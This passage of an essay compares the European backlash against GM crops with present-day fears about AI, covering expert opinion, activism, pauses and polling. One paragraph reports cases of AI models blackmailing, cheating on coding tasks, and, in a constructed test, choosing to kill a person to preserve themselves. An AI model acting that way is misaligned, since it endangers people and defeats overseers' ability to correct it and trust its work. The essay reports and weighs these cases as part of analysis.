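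So the argument's arithmetic is sound, but it failed for crops because the probability is negligible. That leaves the question about AI open. People who fear AI do describe a chain of events, in which a system more capable than humans pursues its own aims and resists correction. The assumption of constant risk also looks doubtful for AI, where the risk may rise because each generation of systems is more capable than the last. But none of this gives a value for p, which has to come from evidence about AI. Anyone who skips that step by calling the harm infinite would have to ban GM maize as well. Novella accepts that a real risk of human extinction deserves close to zero tolerance, but he doesn't think GM crops pose one.

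### How alike are the two alarms?

The clearest difference is in expert opinion. By the time of the European dispute, experts on GM crops were mostly trying to reassure the public. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that scientists had reached a consensus that GM food is safe to eat, yet only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood its health effects very well. AI researchers have no such consensus. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, many experts, including current and former employees of the companies building the most advanced systems, warn of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Boran conceded in September 2026 that the loudest alarms now come from AI's own architects, and called that "a genuinely new development".

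AI researchers' fear of their own invention isn't entirely new, and the precedent helps the sceptics. Paul Berg also feared his own invention, but the epidemic he worried about never came, which shows that insiders can be wrong about what they invent.

Sceptics have two other answers. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that a count of worried experts, who share everyone else's biases, is a poor substitute for evidence. This is a fair criticism of the worried side. The consensus on GM food rests on hundreds of studies of food that people were already eating, while forecasts of AI catastrophe concern systems that nobody has built yet. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, suspects that AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with potential future risks, just as tobacco companies protected themselves by spreading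 doubt about the harm they were doing. This may explain some of what executives say, but it is a less convincing explanation for the concerns of people who have left the companies and have no product to promote.

The evidence of danger also differs. Researchers spent decades looking for harm from GM food, and the most famous evidence of it came from Séralini's flawed rat study. But nobody disputes that AI models have misbehaved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), list several cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves.

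Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, reply that such behaviour is rare and looks human, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict alien motives. The rarity matters, and a contrived test shows that a model can behave this way but doesn't measure how often it would. The point about human motives is weaker because, as a commenter on the article pointed out, a powerful system that blackmails people for recognisably human reasons is still dangerous. These incidents fall far short of showing that AI will kill everyone, but they mean that concern about AI risk starts from observed faults in the product, which the fear of GM food never did.

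The last difference is whether people could undo the harm. Farmers can stop planting a seed, and buyers could refuse the unapproved GM rice of 2006. Resistant weeds and escaped genes are harder to reverse, though they do limited damage.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI offers no such second chance, because engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and those methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Barnett and his co-authors see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary between the two kinds of system. They point out that Microsoft is powerful enough to be hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice faults and correct them, as they did with cars and planes. They cite OpenAI's language models, which became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5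 as the company released them and fixed what went wrong.

The optimists are right only if AI capability grows gradually, the warning signs are visible, and fixes that work on weak systems keep working on strong ones. Whether these conditions hold is probably the main point of disagreement. The GM case provides little evidence about them, because a plant doesn't become better at resisting the farmer's control as breeders improve it.

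### The backlash reading

Some scientists took the opposite lesson from the GM case. In The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence risks GM-style public backlash, experts warn* (2017), researchers complained that AI had no testing standards and no organisation equipped to investigate accidents. Imperial College London had told a parliamentary inquiry that, if serious accidents occurred, weak regulation could lead to a backlash "not dissimilar to that seen with genetically modified food". University College London gave the same warning. *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (Laursen, 2018) reported that the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, the incoming president of the British Science Association, had repeated it. He feared that regulation would come too late, the public sector would then fail to make full use of AI, and inequality would grow as a result.

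*Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, an AI Pulse essay, draws the parallel by describing a technology without naming it. In its description, American public money helped create the technology, most scientists and officials consider its products safe, and a few commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. Much of this fits GM crops and AI equally well, but the part about scientists now fits AI rather badly.

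Al-Khalili and the two universities were trying to protect a technology they valued. Most of them were worried about lost benefits, and extinction was barely a concern. Etzioni mentions the 2017 warning and says the researchers "bet on the wrong half" of the analogy, because the GM backlash eventually faded. That conclusion seems hasty, since the backlash in Europe lasted long enough for seed companies to lose most of the market there.

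The backlash reading explains the European revolt poorly. No serious accident with a GM crop set it off. Europe did have oversight, and campaigners used its approval procedure to stop the crops. The United States had looser rules and a milder reaction. Europeans lacked officials they trusted and labels on GM food, though labels had not hurt sales of Zeneca's tomato paste. The history therefore supports openness and choice more clearly than it supports regulation in general. Even the scientists in the Guardian's report disagreed about regulation. Mark Walport, the government's former chief scientist, wanted close monitoring of AI in use but was wary of rules that might hamper research.

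Trust may also work differently for AI. Zhang and Dafoe describe distrust of companies and regulators as a compelling explanation for opposition to GM food. But when they surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, trust in the institutions developing and managing AI did not predict support for developing it.

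## Does the GM case show that AI could be held back?

Campaigners who want to slow AI down see the same history more hopefully, as evidence that public pressure can hold back a profitable technology. That could be true whether or not GM crops were dangerous, so their good safety record doesn't count against it.

Harrison (2023) gives the fullest version in *Efficacy of AI Activism* and in a longer study of the GM protests written alongside it. For the longer study, he spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians. He spent only about ten more hours researching social movements, and was less sure of his lessons for AI than of his history. He also disclosed that he had joined several AI protests.

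He chose GM crops partly because powerful companies were behind them, as with AI, and partly because no disaster had shown them doing large-scale harm. Opponents of nuclear power could point to the Fukushima meltdown, and opponents of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, could point to the ozone hole. AI had produced nothing comparable by 2023. If people only restrained a technology after a catastrophe, AI protesters would have to wait for one, and by then it might be too late to restrain AI.

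He thought protests could in principle lead the US to pause AI development, but that a pause was unlikely in the next few years, mainly because no party in power wanted one.

Harrison also estimated how much protest, including public advocacy, had contributed to several past decisions. Each figure is his estimate of the outcome's probability with protests minus its probability without them.

| Outcome | Percentage points added by protest |
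|---|---|
| Harvard researchers halt a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| The EU stops approving GM crops | 30–50 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Governments ban CFCs at home in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

By his estimate, if the EU moratorium had a 20% chance of happening without the protesters, they raised it to between 50% and 70%. His figures are educated guesses, and he had researched most of the cases for only a few hours. The GM figure is based on more reading and seems reasonable, given how much campaigners did to obstruct the approval system and how much supermarkets did for their own commercial reasons.

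### Other lists of restrained technologies

Harrison was answering Mustafa Suleyman, whose book *The Coming Wave* argues that technologies useful across the whole economy always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out foreign technology for almost 300 years, but both gave way. Harrison replied that "in the end" could mean a year or three centuries, and that even a short delay might be vital if AI is as dangerous as he fears. He also thought electricity and the printing press were poor comparisons, because scattered inventors developed them, whereas a few very large companies build the most advanced AI.

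Other writers have listed precedents for restraint but say little about GM crops. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies slowed by concern about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, human cloning and a strep A vaccine that American regulators kept out of human trials for decades. "Genetic modification of foods" is on her list, but she doesn't discuss it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists "GMOs, in some countries" among cases that its researchers consider plausible but have not investigated.

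Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) covers cases such as weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and the 31 to 38 national nuclear weapons programmes, most of which governments abandoned. It doesn't discuss GM crops. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons nobody built. But he isn't optimistic about AI. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it made any money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and he judged all three conditions absent or weaker for AI.

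GM crops are a useful addition to his list because they met only one of these conditions. Several companies were already selling them at a profit, but public dislike was enough to keep them out of most of Europe.

### How far did the restraint go?

The campaign held back GM crops considerably in the EU. Researchers and companies ran 264 field trials of GM crops there in 1997 and only 56 in 2002. Activists contributed to the fall by destroying test plots, but companies also had less reason to test crops they no longer expected to sell. By 2018 European farmers were growing about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, all of it one kind of maize, while American farmers were growing more than 70 million. Even the Philippines, where courts have blocked Golden Rice, grows about seven times as much GM maize as Europe.

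GM farming hardly slowed down in the rest of the world. Global sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, the year the five ministers announced their blockade. Europe now has about 0.05% of the area planted with GM crops, which implies a world total of roughly 200 million hectares. European farmers also kept feeding imported GM soya to their animals. Harrison told a reader that he hadn't known about these imports, which weaken his case somewhat because European money was still helping to fund GM farming in other countries.

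The restraint has lasted in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the June 2026 rules on gene-edited plants the most radical change to EU regulation of GMOs in three decades, but those rules still leave the older kind of GM crop under the old law.

Whether this counts as success depends on what the campaigners feared. Those who wanted GM food out of French supermarkets got nearly everything they asked for, but those who believed, like Taleb and his co-authors, that GM crops could ruin life across the planet got almost nothing, since American farmers were planting millions of hectares of them. People who fear an AI catastrophe are in the second group's position, because a ban in France won't protect the French if a company in Texas loses control of a dangerous system.

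A restraint can also work without being wise. One reader complained that Harrison had treated the moratorium as a model without mentioning that most plant scientists consider it a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops, and he had already written that worries about AI seemed more legitimate. This objection does not undermine his point about political feasibility. But if protesters can stop a product that the evidence supports, their success does not show that they are right, and the same methods could block a safe and useful form of AI.

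### Would the same causes work on AI?

AI is harder to give up than GM food, which offered shoppers very little. By Harrison's account, more than a quarter of the public already used AI daily in 2023. But he argued that a ban on training more powerful models would let people keep the ones they have. That would make a pause much easier to win support for than a ban on use, although people would still miss out on whatever later models could have done for them.

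AI also has no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets. Harrison doubted that boycotts could stop AI development, because the companies were not relying on short-term profit (OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022), AI was built into too many products to avoid, and many models were free. The first reason gets weaker as the companies come to depend on paying customers. Pressure from employees may work better. In 2018 about 3,000 Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But the Pentagon could hire another company, whereas European food manufacturers had no other supermarkets to sell to.

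It is less clear whether the biotechnology industry or the AI industry has the stronger lobby. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Harrison guessed that AI companies were spending less. A critic replied that American technology lobbying came to $957 million in 2023 alone, though only part of that was about AI.

Individual EU governments could delay or block a GM crop, and each new national ban added to the pressure for stricter rules everywhere. The EU's AI Act leaves member states much less room to set tougher rules for the most advanced models. American states have more freedom, but Harrison expected a company facing strict limits on training in California to move to Texas.

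Data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, have since given local opponents something to block. Politics and Rights Review's *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (2026) says protests against them are reshaping American elections, in a contest between state regulation and federal attempts to override it. This looks a little like Europe in 1998. But when a town refuses a data centre, it mostly gets built in another town, unless so many places refuse that companies run short of sites.

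The campaign against GM crops had allies in government, since Green parties and sympathetic Christian Democrats held office in several European countries during the dispute. Harrison was pessimistic about an AI pause mainly because he could find no equivalent allies for it. The position in 2026 is more mixed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The GM campaigners had no such help, because the seed companies of the 1990s were pressing for approvals. But President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and he has far more power over American AI companies than any Green minister had over Monsanto.

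**Public opinion.** Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

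These numbers look better for campaigners than any the opponents of GM food had in 1999, when only 24% of all Europeans surveyed counted as firm opponents. But the comparison is loose, because the European researchers set a strict test for opposition, while people can easily answer "too fast" without supporting a pause. About half of the Americans also wanted the government to prioritise innovation. The unease isn't clearly tied to either party, since 39% trusted neither to handle AI well. In 2023 Harrison cited a survey in which fewer than one American in 200 named AI as the country's most important political issue. According to Ortutay and Sanders, data centres were prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections, so politicians now have more reason to care.

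**Trigger events.** Harrison thought AI could have its own equivalent of BSE or Dolly the sheep, perhaps mass redundancies or a strike by safety researchers. ChatGPT's release had drawn a lot of attention but, as far as he could tell, had not clearly shifted opinion. Data centres may now be partly serving as a trigger, because someone angry about noise or electricity bills can join the opposition without having a view on human extinction.

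General public anger helps a movement grow, but it can also lead to the wrong rules. One critic of Harrison's comparison warned that politicians who respond to such anger without understanding the technical danger may do more harm than good. European governments responded to anger about GM food with labels and traceability, which made sense for shoppers who wanted a choice. A government that responded to anger about AI with quieter data centres and cheaper electricity could satisfy most voters without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

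### Rival countries and things that can be copied

Rivalry between states is probably the biggest difference between the two cases. Many American politicians see falling behind in AI as a military danger, which no government thought about GM maize. Grace sets out the resulting objection that campaigners would mostly slow down the United States, and within it the most careful companies, so less careful developers elsewhere would get to dangerous AI first.

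The GM case partly supports this objection, since the European halt did not stop planting in the Americas. But Europe was mainly a customer for GM seed, and American companies led the industry. A pause in the United States, where companies build many of the leading AI models, would be more like the US government stopping Monsanto. Competitors in other countries might catch up, but they would have to do more of the research themselves, and teams of leading researchers are hard to rebuild abroad.

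Harrison adds that protesters have sometimes succeeded even against a strategically valuable technology. In 1989 a movement in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 planned nuclear tests, and the test site closed two years later. But people already knew what nuclear weapons could do, and the Soviet Union kept its existing weapons.

Grace argues that countries can coordinate without a world government if enough people see that something is against their interests, just as no treaty is needed to stop people from eating sand. If Chinese and American leaders both believed that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, neither would see an advantage in building it first. Differing beliefs also help explain why restraint on GM crops stayed regional. Farmers and governments in Argentina and the United States didn't share Europe's fears and saw a chance to make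 money. For AI, persuading rival governments of the danger may therefore matter more than the size of the protests at home.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar view by looking at two moratoriums that scientists proposed on their own work in genetic engineering, rather than at GM crops. The 1970s moratorium on recombining DNA held because a fairly small group of researchers agreed about the risks and the questions were mostly technical. The one on editing human embryos was less successful. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and leading researchers then disagreed about whether a new moratorium was needed. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. He notes that even many of the people who signed a 2023 open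 letter calling for one ignored it.

He is probably right about voluntary pauses, but European ministers and supermarkets restricted GM crops even though most experts said the crops were not dangerous. Governments could likewise enforce an AI pause without a consensus among researchers, provided they controlled something the companies needed.

Vermeer thinks a technology is much easier to hold back when it depends on physical things. Genetic engineers work with cell cultures and patients, which regulators can check on. Seeds can multiply, but they have to be physically transported, and officials can test a cargo for GM grain. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Vermeer compares this with American export controls on encryption software, which hurt American companies and still failed to keep strong encryption from people determined to get it. The best physical target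 for restricting AI is the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Controlling chips lets governments restrict the training of new models, but it doesn't let them recall a model that has already leaked.

### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, now of Mechanize, worries that an AI pause could last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he put the chance at 10% to 50% that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. He expects an AI pause to be extended in the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. Lifting the pause would also become more frightening over time, since companies could suddenly use years of accumulated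 computing power.

Barnett thinks only a worldwide police state could keep such a pause going for many decades, because AI keeps getting cheaper to build. If an international ban raised the cost of computer hardware by 1,000%, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in about a decade, since the price of computation has halved every two to three years. Better algorithms could do so sooner. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months, a rate that would make up for hardware costing eleven times as much in less than three years. But both trends come from periods of heavy investment, and would probably slow if a long pause drove money and researchers into other fields.

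Readers who replied to Barnett thought he had the politics wrong. One argued that governments would sooner give up on a pause than accept totalitarian rule to maintain it, so if a pause failed, AI development would probably resume. Another wanted restrictions that regulators could lift for particular systems as researchers learned to make them safe, and thought governments should develop a way to stop AI before they needed one. Barnett's own examples also weaken the police-state argument. American regulation has kept nuclear capacity roughly flat since 1990 without a police state, although a reactor is far harder to hide than a computer program.

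Barnett doesn't mention GM crops, but they fit his worry about duration better than the German reactors do. The ministers who had blocked approvals got the rules they demanded, and approvals resumed. Yet European farmers still grow almost no GM crops, because hostile governments found other ways to refuse them and supermarkets had no reason to bring them back. Anyone designing a temporary AI pause would need to plan for this, because a clear end date removes the legal barrier, but companies may still face opponents who used the pause to organise.
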